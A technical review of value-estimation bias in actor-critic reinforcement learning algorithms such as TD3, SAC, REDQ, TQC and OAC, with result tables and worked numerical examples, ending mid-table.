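In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues compared clipped double Q-learning with DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d over a million steps. They reported that clipped double Q-learning greatly reduced overestimation, and said only that it "may" cause underestimation.

Later studies found that TD3 does underestimate. In 2021, *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* compared TD3's estimates with returns on six tasks over a million steps. The critics overestimated at first and underestimated later. On Ant, the underestimation kept growing as the true values rose. On Humanoid, Swimmer and BipedalWalker, it stabilised once the true values levelled off.

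The curves are in raw units, so the growing gap on Ant does not necessarily mean the critics became less accurate relative to the returns.

In 2022, Li and colleagues measured bias in the value estimates of deterministic algorithms on HalfCheetah and Walker2d over three million steps. DDPG overestimated and TD3 underestimated. SD3, which applies a softmax to reduce TD3's underestimation, also had a much larger absolute bias than their own method.

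A more recent study, *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025), also found that TD3 underestimated on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with the bias averaged over five seeds and the last ten evaluations of each run. Lowering an adjustable setting in the paper's new methods moved their bias from negative to positive, so the sign can differ even among closely related algorithms.

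SAC probably underestimates action values less than TD3's results suggest. One reason is that TD3's actor is trained on one critic, so taking the minimum of the two critics can remove many of the errors the actor exploits. SAC's actor is trained on the minimum itself, so more of the errors it exploits can remain.

The other reason is that TD3 adds clipped noise to the next action in its training target, but the policy it evaluates takes noise-free actions. If the noise lowers the average reward from 5 to 4.9 per step, a critic that fits its targets perfectly predicts values 2% below the noise-free returns. SAC's targets and a correctly run rollout sample actions from the same policy, so SAC does not have this source of underestimation.

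### Measurements from 2026

Researchers still disagree about the direction of SAC's bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes the minimum of the two critics as tending to underestimate. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, July 2026) treats overestimation as a remaining problem for both SAC and TD3.

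Gao and colleagues plotted the critic's estimate minus the return on six Gym tasks over two million steps, with ten runs per algorithm. They report large errors for SAC and TD3 early in training, with pronounced oscillations. They do not say whether SAC's final bias was positive or negative on any task. Their results are therefore better evidence of early instability than of lasting overestimation.

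Part of SAC's early error may come from the measurement, because the paper defines the true value by rewards alone, while SAC's critic also includes entropy terms. In the earlier made-up run, this mismatch made an exact critic look far too high at the start of training. It cannot explain all the early errors, because TD3 has no entropy terms and also had large ones.

The same paper calls the plotted quantity a "TD-error", which normally means the difference between an estimate and its training target. If both the estimate and its target are 50 below the true value, this temporal-difference error is zero but the bias is −50. A smooth curve of either quantity is therefore weak evidence about the other.

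*A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos, 2026) reports how often critics' estimates exceeded observed returns. Its method, GeZo-SAC, lowers each critic's estimate by a learned amount and moves closer to the minimum as the critics disagree more. The paper compares GeZo-SAC with SAC, TD3 and other algorithms on four MuJoCo tasks.

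On Hopper, the SAC and TD3 critics' estimates almost never exceeded the Monte Carlo returns. This suggests widespread underestimation, because the estimates of a critic with small errors spread evenly around zero would exceed noisy returns about half the time. On Ant, SAC's estimates exceeded the returns more often than GeZo-SAC's did.

Roditis and colleagues compared the critics with returns that leave out entropy, which would lower SAC's overestimation frequency even if its critic were exact. This problem does not affect TD3's result on Hopper. Cutting returns off at the time limit would raise the frequency for both algorithms, so it cannot explain a value near zero. The frequency does not measure the size of the errors. A critic that is always 1 too low and one that is always 100 too low would both have a frequency of zero.

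### When the sign is negative, and what the protocols explain

The table summarises the measurements. "Not applicable" means that the algorithm has no entropy terms.

| Source | Algorithm | Tasks | Runs | Comparison | Entropy in returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | SAC | Humanoid, Ant, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 5 | First 200 states of ten fresh episodes | Not mentioned | −10% to −1% |
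| Chen and colleagues | SAC, replay ratio 20 | Ant and three others | 5 | Every pair in fresh episodes | Not mentioned | Fluctuating and uneven |
| Zhou and colleagues | Discrete SAC | Frostbite, MsPacman | 3 | Estimates and true values during training | Not mentioned | Negative |
| Gao and colleagues | SAC and TD3 | Six Gym tasks | 10 | Estimate minus return during training | Left out | Large early errors, no final sign given |
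| Roditis and colleagues | SAC and TD3 | Four MuJoCo tasks | 5 | How often estimates exceed returns | Left out | Almost never on Hopper |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | Clipped double Q-learning | Hopper, Walker2d | Not given | 1,000 episodes from stored states | Not applicable | Much less overestimation than DDPG |
| *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* | TD3 | Six MuJoCo and Box2D tasks | Not given | 1,000 fresh episodes | Not applicable | Positive early, then negative |
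| Li and colleagues | TD3 | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 6 | 1,000 stored states | Not applicable | Negative |
| *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* | TD3 | Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 5 | Last ten evaluations | Not applicable | Negative |

The bias is most often negative when an algorithm trains on the minimum of two critics, makes few updates per environment step and has already learned a reasonable policy. All the TD3 studies that report the sign of the bias late in training fit this pattern, as do the SAC results on walking tasks.

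Positive bias is more common with a single critic, early in training, and at high replay ratios. A single critic overestimated on every task where Duan and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues tried it. TD3's critics start too high, and Hussing and colleagues found that SAC's estimates can diverge upward at a high replay ratio. Unusual tasks can matter too, as in Tran and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, where a SAC baseline with two critics overestimated.

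Differences in protocol alone could lead two studies to report opposite signs for SAC's bias. Leaving entropy out of the Monte Carlo returns can make an exact critic seem 10% too low on Humanoid at α = 0.054. Including returns cut off at a time limit can make an exact critic seem 11% too high on a task with steady rewards. SAC's measured bias was no larger than either error on any of the four continuous-control tasks.

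Protocol errors are less likely to explain differences within one study. Duan and colleagues measured one and two critics the same way, and the results on Humanoid differed by 26 percentage points. Time limits also cannot explain why TD3's bias went from positive to negative during training, because the false overestimate they cause tends to grow as the policy improves.

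## Does underestimation slow down learning?

Underestimation can slow learning when it is uneven. If the critics undervalue every action in a state by the same amount, the actor still prefers the best one. But if they undervalue some actions more than others, the agent may stop trying those actions and never collect the data that would correct the error. The evidence is strongest on hard tasks such as Humanoid and with very small actor networks, though no experiment so far has isolated underestimation as the cause.

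### Why low values looked safer

Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimates to overestimates because the actor moves towards overvalued actions and away from undervalued ones. Suppose a state has two actions, each truly worth 10, and the critics estimate one of them at 14. The actor moves towards that action, so 14 enters the target of every step that leads to the state, and the error spreads to earlier states. If the critics estimate one action at 6 instead, the actor takes the other action, and the 6 never enters a target.

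This filter works only if the critics value some other good action correctly. If taking the minimum gives both actions a value of 9, the target uses 9, and bootstrapping passes the error of 1 on to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues' argument therefore shows that the actor does not amplify underestimation, but not that the underestimation stays small.

Underestimation can last because the agent avoids actions that the critics undervalue. When the critics overvalue an action, the agent tries it, gets a lower return than predicted and learns from the result.

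The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls underestimation "usually less dangerous" than overestimation because underestimation may slow policy improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that look good but aren't.

In one of Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, taking the minimum of the two critics lowered the score. They added only this change to DDPG, with their own network sizes and training settings, and averaged the final returns over ten runs.

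| Task | DDPG, their settings | Same, with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 564 | 3,819 |
| Walker2d | 2,362 | 3,979 |
| Hopper | 1,062 | 1,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,401 | 6,470 |

The loss on HalfCheetah is more than twice the standard deviation between runs reported for the full TD3 algorithm on that task. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so an agent that tries an overvalued action loses some reward but not the rest of the episode. This may be why overestimation does less harm there, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

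### Uniform and uneven bias

Kleuker and colleagues point out that shifting SAC's critic by an amount that depends only on the state leaves the policy gradient unchanged. But taking the minimum can shift the values of two actions in the same state by different amounts, as a version of the earlier example with actions worth 10 and 9 shows. With finitely many actions, the policy that maximises SAC's objective chooses each with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The table uses α = 0.2.

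| Values the actor uses | Action A | Action B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 9 | 99.3% |
| Both 5 too low | 5 | 4 | 99.3% |
| Mean of two critics | 10 | 9 | 99.3% |
| Minimum of two critics | 7 | 8.5 | 0.06% |

In the last two rows, the critics give 13 and 7 for action A, and 9.5 and 8.5 for action B. Their average is correct for both actions, but the gap between them is larger for A. Taking the minimum lowers each estimate by half the gap, which is 3 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks below B even though it is the better action. The agent would then choose A about once in 1,800 visits.

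Critics tend to disagree most about actions they have little data on, so taking their minimum penalises those actions most. Fujimoto and colleagues counted this preference for less noisy estimates as a benefit, but it is a drawback for exploration.

A constant shift in every target still produces an uneven bias, because the shift stops accumulating when the episode ends. With critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.95, as in the earlier example task, the bias is −12.5 for a robot that keeps walking and −4.9 for one that will fall in 50 steps. The critics therefore underestimate the gap in value between walking and falling by 7.6. The true gap is about 300 in that task, so walking still ranks higher, but the bias might reverse the ranking where the true values are close.

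### A false peak can trap the policy

Ciosek and colleagues argue that SAC and TD3 suffer from "pessimistic underexploration". If the lower bound that the actor maximises has a peak at an action where the true value has none, the policy centres on that peak and narrows around it. The agent then rarely samples actions far from the peak, which it would need to do to discover the mistake.

In a simple model, the bound falls by ka²/2 at distance a from its peak. The Gaussian policy that maximises SAC's objective then has a standard deviation of √(α/k), ignoring the tanh function. With α = 0.2 and k = 20, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the agent would choose an action more than 0.5 from the peak less than once in a million draws.

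The entropy term keeps the policy from shrinking to a single point, but the policy stays centred on the false peak. Automatic temperature adjustment does not reliably fix this, because it holds the entropy near its target only on average across states. The policy can still be very narrow in one state and broad in others.

An upper bound behaves differently. A false peak in an upper bound attracts the agent, which then collects the data that lowers the peak.

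Ciosek and colleagues looked for the problem in SAC agents training on Ant. They plotted the lower bound and the policy along a random direction in six randomly chosen states. In one state, the policy was concentrated around a peak in the lower bound. The plots do not include the true values, so they show that the policy can narrow but not that the peak was false.

They also point out that a Gaussian policy explores inefficiently because it samples equally often on both sides of its mean. The policy changes slowly, so its recent versions have usually explored one side already, and sampling there again teaches the critics little.

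### Exploring with an upper bound

Optimistic Actor-Critic, or OAC, is Ciosek and colleagues' remedy for both problems. It trains a normal policy on pessimistic values but collects data with a separate exploration policy. This second policy follows an upper bound, which adds the critics' disagreement instead of subtracting it:

Q_UB(s, a) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 + β_UB |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

The exploration policy has to stay close to the normal one, both to keep training stable and because OAC approximates the upper bound by a straight line that is accurate only nearby. OAC measures closeness by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and limits it to δ. The best exploration policy under this limit is a Gaussian with the same covariance Σ as the normal policy and a shifted mean:

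μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here μ_T is the normal policy's mean, and g is the slope of the upper bound with respect to the action at that mean. The slope sets only the direction of the shift, so with a single action dimension the mean always moves by √(2δ) standard deviations.

Ciosek and colleagues set √(2δ) to 6.86, so the narrow policy in the example above would explore around an action 0.69 away from the false peak. The remedy weakens as the policy narrows, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 the shift would be only 0.07.

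The experiments compared OAC with SAC on five MuJoCo tasks:

- **Humanoid:** with four updates per environment step, OAC's final return was 5,033 ± 147 and SAC's was 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). OAC also used a slightly slower target network.
- **Ant:** OAC was somewhat better.
- **Hopper:** OAC's final return matched the best known at the time.
- **Walker2d:** the two algorithms performed equally well.
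- **HalfCheetah:** the results varied too much between runs to show a difference.

Another test kept the shifted policy but made it follow the lower bound instead of the upper one. Performance fell on Humanoid, the hardest task, and changed little or not at all on the others, so optimism itself mattered mainly on Humanoid.

OAC's critics still trained on the minimum, so OAC did not learn from less pessimistic values than SAC. Its actor was more pessimistic than SAC's, with a pessimism level of 3.65 at one update per step and 2.54 at four, compared with 1 for SAC's minimum. The hyperparameter search covered actor levels from 1 to 7, so it could not have chosen a less pessimistic actor than SAC's. The results are consistent with the view that pessimism harms learning through the data the agent collects, but they provide little evidence about whether less biased critics would help.

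*Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) warns that optimistic exploration as aggressive as OAC's can be risky when the size of the overestimation is poorly understood.

### Stuck at a poor policy with accurate values

A learner can also get stuck even if its exploration isn't pessimistic. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies unclipped double Q-learning on a problem with two states and γ = 0.99, where each estimate has a random error between −1 and +1. In one state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 per step or leave for the other state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100.

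If the learner already values the first state at 110, the errors are too small to make leaving look better than staying. If it values that state at 100.16, staying looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, only 0.26 more than leaving. The errors then make the learner leave 38% of the time, and the average value of its choices is again 100.16, so the low estimate persists. An estimate of 101.16 also reproduces itself in this way.

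In a simulation with slightly different noise, nearly a third of 1,000 runs had not found the best solution after 200,000 iterations. Ren and colleagues started every run at a value of 100, next to the trap, so this fraction does not show how often a learner starting elsewhere would fall into it.

Ren and colleagues attribute the trap to underestimation, but they measure it relative to the value of the best possible policy. They prove that each of these self-sustaining values is the true value of some random policy, in this case one that keeps leaving by mistake. The bias at all three points is zero relative to the value of the learner's own policy, so a rollout test would show accurate critics and a poor policy.

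The trap was much milder for clipped double Q-learning. In a slightly modified problem, the self-sustaining values were 100.49, 101.83 and 101.92, so the worst was 1.4% below the best, compared with 8.9% in the original problem. Ren and colleagues also set a lower bound on the targets in Atari games, using values they calculated from a simplified table of the collected data. Clipped double Q-learning barely beat the unclipped version without the bound, but beat it in most games with the bound. This suggests that pessimism can help once something limits how low the values go. The bound also made the targets less variable, which may account for some of the gain.

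### How much pessimism is too much

*Realistic Actor-Critic* tests different amounts of pessimism in a chain of states. The agent starts near one end, where it can finish at once for a reward of 0.1. To earn a reward of 1 at the other end, it has to cross states with random rewards that average zero. With γ = 0.9, crossing is worth about 0.48, which is better than finishing at once, but the random rewards make this hard to detect.

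The most pessimistic learner settled on the small reward early and was slow to improve. Moderately optimistic exploration sped up learning, but the most optimistic setting slowed it down again. All the learners eventually converged, so underestimation slowed learning in this problem but did not trap the agent permanently.

RAC trains one network to represent many policies, each with its own pessimism level, and explores with the less pessimistic ones. The RAC paper compares it with REDQ, the ten-critic variant of SAC. REDQ's critics had a large negative bias on Humanoid, and its policy got stuck at a poor solution. On Ant and Walker2d, the paper found that REDQ explored too little, which slowed learning but did not harm the policy.

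*Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of this work, reports that RAC scored 11,107 on Humanoid after a million steps, compared with 5,504 for REDQ. After 300,000 steps, RAC scored 6,283 on Ant and 5,860 on Walker2d, compared with 5,475 and 5,034 for REDQ, while REDQ was slightly ahead on Hopper.

Several things weaken the case that REDQ's bias caused its poor result on Humanoid:

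- RAC's score at each test is the best average among several policies, while REDQ has only one policy. This favours RAC, though it is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.
- RAC differs from REDQ in many ways besides pessimism. When the researchers removed the family of policies and used OAC's exploration instead, the agent still got stuck on Humanoid, so optimistic exploration alone was not enough.
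- Both versions define the true value by the discounted return and do not mention entropy terms, so part of the negative bias on Humanoid may be false.

The two versions also differ on which tasks are sensitive to pessimism. The 2021 version found that small changes in the pessimism level had a large effect on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper but not on Ant. The later version found that only Humanoid was very sensitive.

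### Small actors

Mastikhina and colleagues approached the question by shrinking SAC's actor to 32%, 5% and 1% of its usual number of weights while keeping the critics at full size. A small actor is useful on a robot, where it has to choose actions quickly, and the critics are needed only during training. On simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, smaller actors earned lower returns, their policies had lower entropy, and their critics gave lower values.

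They then swapped the training data between actors. The smaller the actor that collected the data, the worse a full-sized actor performed after learning from it. In the tasks where shrinking had hurt most, the smallest actor improved when it learned from a full-sized actor's data, although using only such data sometimes made it perform worse. Poor data therefore explains part of the drop in performance. When the agents learned from images, the second test showed no clear effect.

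Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the poor data largely to underestimation, but their measurements do not establish that the critics underestimated. They compared the values from a small actor's critics with those from a full-sized actor's critics, not with Monte Carlo returns. A worse policy has lower true values, so even an exact critic would give lower estimates for it. Suppose the full-sized policy has a true value of 500 and its critics estimate 480, while the small policy has a true value of 300 and its critics estimate 300. The small actor's critics would appear to underestimate by 37.5%, although they are exact and the full-sized actor's critics underestimate.

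Their stronger evidence comes from replacing the minimum with the mean or the maximum of the two critics, in both the critics' target and the actor's objective. Small actors often improved considerably with this change, and on hopper-hop they sometimes beat a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The mean also helped when the researchers hid two thirds of the actor's inputs. Hussing and colleagues also found the minimum too pessimistic on hopper-hop, at a high replay ratio. These results show that the minimum can hold SAC back when the actor is weak, but not whether the gain came from better exploration, more accurate values or some other change in training. Other researchers have had success without the minimum when they normalised the critics.

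### Raising the values is not enough

In the same study, Mastikhina and colleagues tried five ways of regularising the critics, including layer normalisation and periodically resetting the output layer. Many of these raised the value estimates for the smallest actor but barely improved its returns. If low values alone had caused the poor performance, raising them should have helped more.

*Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) examines whether overestimation helps instead, by encouraging the agent to try new actions. Raising the method's setting τ makes the value targets favour better actions more strongly. Overestimation after three million steps generally rose with τ. But in many tasks, including hopper-hop and three humanoid tasks, most of the gain in returns came at values of τ up to 0.6, where there was little or no overestimation.

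*Deep Double Q-learning* similarly reports that lower overestimation did not necessarily bring better scores in Atari games. The network architecture, the training data and the replay ratio all affect the bias, but each also affects learning in other ways. A change in returns after a change in bias is therefore weak evidence that the bias caused it.

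## Which ways of combining critics reduce the bias?

Most proposed remedies for biased critics change only the next-state value in the training target. Some take the minimum over a few critics drawn from a larger group, and others drop the highest predicted returns, blend a low estimate with a higher one, or subtract a penalty. Most can move the bias up or down predictably. But researchers usually chose the settings by comparing agents' returns, and not every study measured the critics' bias against rollouts.

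### A minimum over a random pair of critics

REDQ, the version of SAC that Chen and colleagues built for high replay ratios, has ten critics with different random starting weights. After each environment step, it repeats four operations 20 times:

1. Draw a batch from the replay buffer.
2. Pick two of the ten critics at random.
3. Compute one target from the smaller of those two target critics' estimates: y = r + γ[ min(Q̄ᵢ, Q̄ⱼ) − α log π(a′|s′) ].
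4. Move all ten critics towards y, and update their target networks as in SAC.

The actor then takes one step towards actions that have a high average value across all ten critics.

Two settings control the target: the number of critics, N, and the number under the minimum, M. Chen and colleagues analysed them in a simplified version with a table of values, a finite list of actions and no actor. It picks the action whose smallest estimate among the M chosen critics is highest. They assume that the errors average zero and are independent, and that all critics have the same error distribution for a given action. The expected error of the target then has four properties:

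- It does not depend on N.
- It is zero or positive when M = 1.
- It never rises as M grows.
- It becomes negative once M is large enough, provided the errors have an upper limit.

The first property holds because every group of M critics has the same error distribution, however many critics are left out. Adding critics instead reduces the variance of their average.

The table shows the size of these effects as the bias before discounting when all actions are equally good, calculated with Lan and colleagues' formula for uniform errors between −τ and τ.

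| Critics under the minimum | 3 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50τ | +0.78τ |
| 2 | +0.09τ | +0.40τ |
| 3 | −0.16τ | +0.13τ |
| 4 | −0.31τ | −0.06τ |

Taking the minimum of M critics brings the bias closest to zero when M is two for three actions and four for eight actions. The best M therefore depends on how much the actor can exploit the critics' errors, which nobody knows in advance for a continuous task.

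The full algorithm departs from these assumptions in two ways. First, the ten critics' errors are correlated, as are those of SAC's two critics. The first and third properties still hold if the critics are interchangeable, but the fourth may fail, because taking the minimum does not remove an error that all the critics share, however many there are.

Second, REDQ's actor follows the average of all ten critics, not just the pair that supplies the target. In the earlier made-up case with three equally good actions and independent Gaussian errors, this average is less noisy than an average of two critics, so the actor exploits errors less. The target is 0.30σ too low, whereas it would be 0.03σ too high if the actor followed the average of only two critics. The number of critics can therefore affect the expected bias through the actor, even though it has no effect in the simplified version.

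Chen and colleagues measured the normalised bias on Ant while varying each setting:

- **Number of critics (2 to 15).** More critics generally made the average bias more stable and more even across state-action pairs, and improved returns. Five critics already helped a lot.
- **Number under the minimum.** A larger M lowered the average bias, as the theorem predicts. They also tried fractional values, such as M = 1.5, which uses one critic in half the updates and two in the rest. When M was too large, the strongly negative bias made learning difficult. M = 2 worked best overall.
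- **Minimum over the whole group.** With more than three critics, the bias became highly negative and accumulated quickly, which destabilised the critics.
- **Randomly weighted average, no minimum.** The average bias was positive.

Another variant averaged the target over all 45 possible pairs of critics. Its bias was similar to REDQ's, but it learned less well on Ant and Hopper. Chen and colleagues suggest that REDQ's random choice of one pair might reduce overfitting or help exploration.

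That variant also shows how much weight REDQ gives each estimate on average. If the ten estimates are sorted from lowest to highest, the lowest has a weight of 20%, the second lowest 17.8%, and so on down to 2.2% for the ninth and zero for the highest.

### Cutting off the top of the predicted returns

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, also discard the highest estimates, but they do so within a distribution of returns. Their method, TQC, builds on SAC. Each critic outputs 25 numbers, called atoms, which together describe the range of returns that could follow an action. Five critics give 125 atoms. TQC sorts them, drops the largest, and uses the rest as targets:

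yᵢ = r + γ[ i-th smallest atom − α log π(a′|s′) ]

TQC drops d atoms per critic, so d = 2 removes 10 of the 125 atoms, or 8%. The actor uses the average of all atoms because the critics already learn from trimmed targets, and trimming again would apply the correction twice.

In a small made-up example, two critics have four atoms each, and TQC drops one atom per critic:

| Case | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Mean | SAC's minimum | TQC |
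|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 42, 48, 52, 58 | 40, 46, 50, 56 | 49 | 48 | 46.3 |
| Critic 1 too high | 52, 58, 62, 68 | 40, 46, 50, 56 | 54 | 48 | 50.3 |
| Critics agree | 42, 48, 52, 58 | 42, 48, 52, 58 | 50 | 50 | 47.3 |

In the second case, both dropped atoms (68 and 62) come from the critic with the higher estimates, which is why TQC pools the atoms before trimming. In the third case, SAC's minimum has no effect, but TQC still lowers the target by 2.7. TQC can therefore correct an overestimate that both critics share. However, it also lowers the target when the critics are exact, because randomness in the environment or policy spreads out the returns too. If returns are Gaussian, dropping the top 8% lowers their mean by 0.16 standard deviations.

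Kuznetsov and colleagues measured bias only on a toy problem with one state, a single action dimension and noisy rewards. They compared averages of 3 to 50 critics, minima of 2 to 10 critics, and TQC with 0 to 16 of 25 atoms dropped. Over 100 runs, TQC could reach the smallest bias and the lowest variance. They averaged the errors over all actions, not just those the policy would choose, so the result is weak evidence about the errors that an actor exploits.

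TQC achieved higher returns than SAC on all five MuJoCo tasks. The number of atoms dropped per critic, d, was tuned separately for each task, to 5 for Hopper, 0 for HalfCheetah and 2 for the others. On HalfCheetah, TQC averaged a return of 18,090 without dropping any atoms, compared with 12,410 for SAC. That gain must come from TQC's other changes, which include using more and larger critics and learning a distribution instead of a single value. Truncation did matter on Humanoid, where dropping two or three atoms per critic worked best. TQC took about 3.4 times as long per step as SAC on that task.

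### Blending a low estimate with a higher one

The next four methods start from TD3, so their actors are deterministic and their targets have no entropy terms.

**Softmax.** Pan, Cai and Huang, in *Softmax Deep Double Deterministic Policy Gradients*, sample 50 actions near the one the actor would take. Their method, SD3, finds the smaller of the two critics' estimates for each action, then averages these with more weight on higher values:

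next-state value = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(κqᵢ)/p(aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the smaller of the two critics' estimates for action i, and p(aᵢ) is the probability density of sampling that action. A larger κ (β in the paper) gives more weight to high values. For three sampled actions with q values of 40, 48 and 50 and equal densities, the result is 46.0 at κ = 0.001, almost the plain average, and 49.4 at κ = 0.5.

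Pan and colleagues prove that this operator reduces DDPG's overestimation and that SD3's bias is at least as high as TD3's. In the example, the softmax is between the average and the maximum, so it can give a lower target than the best action would and a higher one than a random nearby action would. On Hopper and Walker2d, they compared the critics' estimates with rollouts from 1,000 stored states and found a smaller absolute bias for SD3 than for TD3. They chose κ mainly by grid search over values from 0.001 to 0.5.

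**Triplet critics.** *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* adds a third critic and no setting to tune:

next-state value = min( max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂), Q̄₃ )

If the three critics are interchangeable, this formula picks the lowest estimate a third of the time and the middle one otherwise. For independent Gaussian errors and an action chosen without using the estimates, the target is on average 0.282σ too low, exactly half the shift from taking the minimum of two critics. Compounding multiplies both shifts by the same factor, so the final bias should also halve, other things being equal.

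Measurements on six tasks roughly agree, with bias that was negligible in some and slightly more than half of TD3's in others. But the method cannot be adjusted, and if the critics share a positive error, halving the correction leaves more of that error in the target than the full correction would.

**Two actors.** Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics*, train two actors, each of which proposes a next action. Their method, DARC, takes the smaller critic estimate for each action and blends the results:

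next-state value = (1 − ν) × the higher of the two + ν × the lower of the two

For example, if the critics give 50 and 48 for one action and 47 and 45 for the other, the smaller estimates are 48 and 45. With ν = 0.1, the combined value is 47.7. Lyu and colleagues chose ν mainly from a grid between 0 and 0.5.

DARC also adds a penalty λ(Q₁ − Q₂)² to the critics' loss to bring their estimates closer together and reduce the shift caused by taking the minimum. With λ = 0.005, a gap between the critics produces a gradient only 0.5% as large as an equal gap between a critic and its target.

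On Walker2d, DARC with ν = 0 and no penalty had a less negative bias than TD3. Lyu and colleagues describe the full DARC as even less conservative. A higher ν can only lower the target for given estimates, so the penalty or some other difference in training must explain this. On HalfCheetah, the two-actor targets contributed more to DARC's improvement in returns than the penalty did.

**One-parameter blends.** *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (November 2025) also uses two actors. For each of their next actions, it computes how far the resulting target is from the current estimate, and it prefers the action with the smaller difference. A weight v then sets the blend, in one of three ways:

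- **DADC:** v × minimum for the preferred action + (1 − v) × minimum for the other action.
- **DASC:** v × minimum for the preferred action + (1 − v) × the first critic's estimate for the other action.
- **SASC:** v × minimum for the preferred action + (1 − v) × the first critic's estimate for the same action.

If the two critics are interchangeable, SASC's weight is the same on average as the pessimism level β.

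As v fell, the bias rose consistently on all four tasks, fastest for DASC and slowest for SASC. The table gives the measured bias, with the average return in brackets, with v set separately for each task and variant.

| Task | TD3 | DADC | DASC | SASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −187 (3,811) | −155 (5,779) | −139 (5,524) | −161 (4,444) |
| HalfCheetah | −238 (10,105) | −168 (11,694) | −47 (12,137) | −245 (11,187) |
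| Hopper | −23 (3,197) | −33 (3,691) | −27 (3,665) | −35 (3,660) |
| Walker2d | −82 (4,360) | −59 (5,272) | −73 (5,050) | −64 (5,046) |

All three variants had higher returns than TD3 on every task, even on Hopper, where they underestimated action values more than TD3 did. Some of the gain may come from having two actors, which also changes how the agent explores.

SASC's weight was 0 on Ant and Walker2d, so its targets did not include the minimum, but its critics still underestimated action values by 161 and 64, respectively. The minimum therefore cannot be the whole cause of the underestimation, just as in Duan and colleagues' variant with two actors.

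### Penalties based on the spread of values

**Expectiles.** Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, replace SAC's second critic with a network V that estimates a low value for each state. They train it with an expectile loss, a squared error that weights errors in the two directions differently:

loss = τ(Q − V)² if Q ≥ V, and (1 − τ)(Q − V)² if Q < V

At τ = 0.5, V learns the ordinary average of the critic's estimates over the actions stored for a state. Hwang and Hong use τ = 0.01, which makes V close to the lowest estimate. For stored actions valued at 40, 48 and 50, V would be 40.2. The target for their version of SAC, called MAC, blends this with the single critic's estimate:

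y = r + γ[ (1 − ω)Q̄(s′, a′) + ωV(s′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

With Q̄ = 50, V = 40.2 and ω = 0.13, which is their ω for MAC, the next-state value before the entropy term is 48.7. They used the same ω for all tasks but varied it with the base algorithm, from 0.2 for DDPG and TD3 to 0.01 for TQC.

This penalty depends on how much the actions in a state differ in value, not on how uncertain the critic is. The stored action worth 40 lowers the target even if a good policy would never take it. If V were 10 below the critic's estimate in every state, the target would be 1.3 too low before discounting, which compounds to a bias of about −129 at γ = 0.99. In practice, the actor would exploit the single critic's errors, which would offset some of this bias.

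Hwang and Hong plotted the target critics' average values on Ant but did not measure the bias against rollouts. DDPG's values rose far above those of the other methods, which is evidence that DDPG overestimates, but the plot does not show whether MAC's values are too high or too low. MAC's average return over five tasks was 5,717, compared with 5,431 for SAC, and most of the difference came from HalfCheetah.

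**One-step variance.** Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses one critic that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Here σ describes how much the training target for a state and action varies from one sample to the next, which need not match the spread of full returns that TQC models. Özalp's method, STAC, subtracts a multiple of σ in both the critic's target and the actor's objective:

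y = r + γ[ μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

With μ = 50, σ = 4 and β = 0.25, the next-state value is 49 before the entropy term. This β is not on the same scale as SAC's pessimism level, because σ does not measure disagreement between the critics.

Özalp derives a value of β large enough to prevent overestimation, which is the largest σ over all states and actions, divided by 2α̃. Here α̃ is at least α, and falls towards α as each policy update exploits the critic more fully. If α̃ were 0.2 and σ were 4 everywhere, the bound would be β = 10. The experiments used values of β from 0 to 0.5, so the theory does not help much in choosing β.

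In the experiments, a higher β made the difference between the critic's prediction and the observed return more negative. Returns were often worse when this difference was clearly positive or too negative. The policy acted deterministically in the test episodes, so the measured zero point may be wrong for a critic that learns soft values. Comparing values of β on the same task is more reliable.

Özalp also compared STAC with a version that has two such critics and takes their minimum. STAC did better on eight of nine tasks, but it used the best β and dropout settings found for each task, whereas the minimum has no adjustable strength. In a navigation test with a randomly penalised danger zone, agents with a higher β took a longer route around the zone. Penalising the spread of outcomes therefore also changes which policy the agent prefers, even if the critic makes no errors.

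### What the tuned settings have in common

Three of these methods have a setting that researchers tuned for each task, and a larger value means more pessimism in all three. The table gives the setting with the best return in Özalp's sweep and the settings chosen for TQC and DASC.

| Task | TQC, atoms dropped of 25 | STAC, β | DASC, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0 | 0 |
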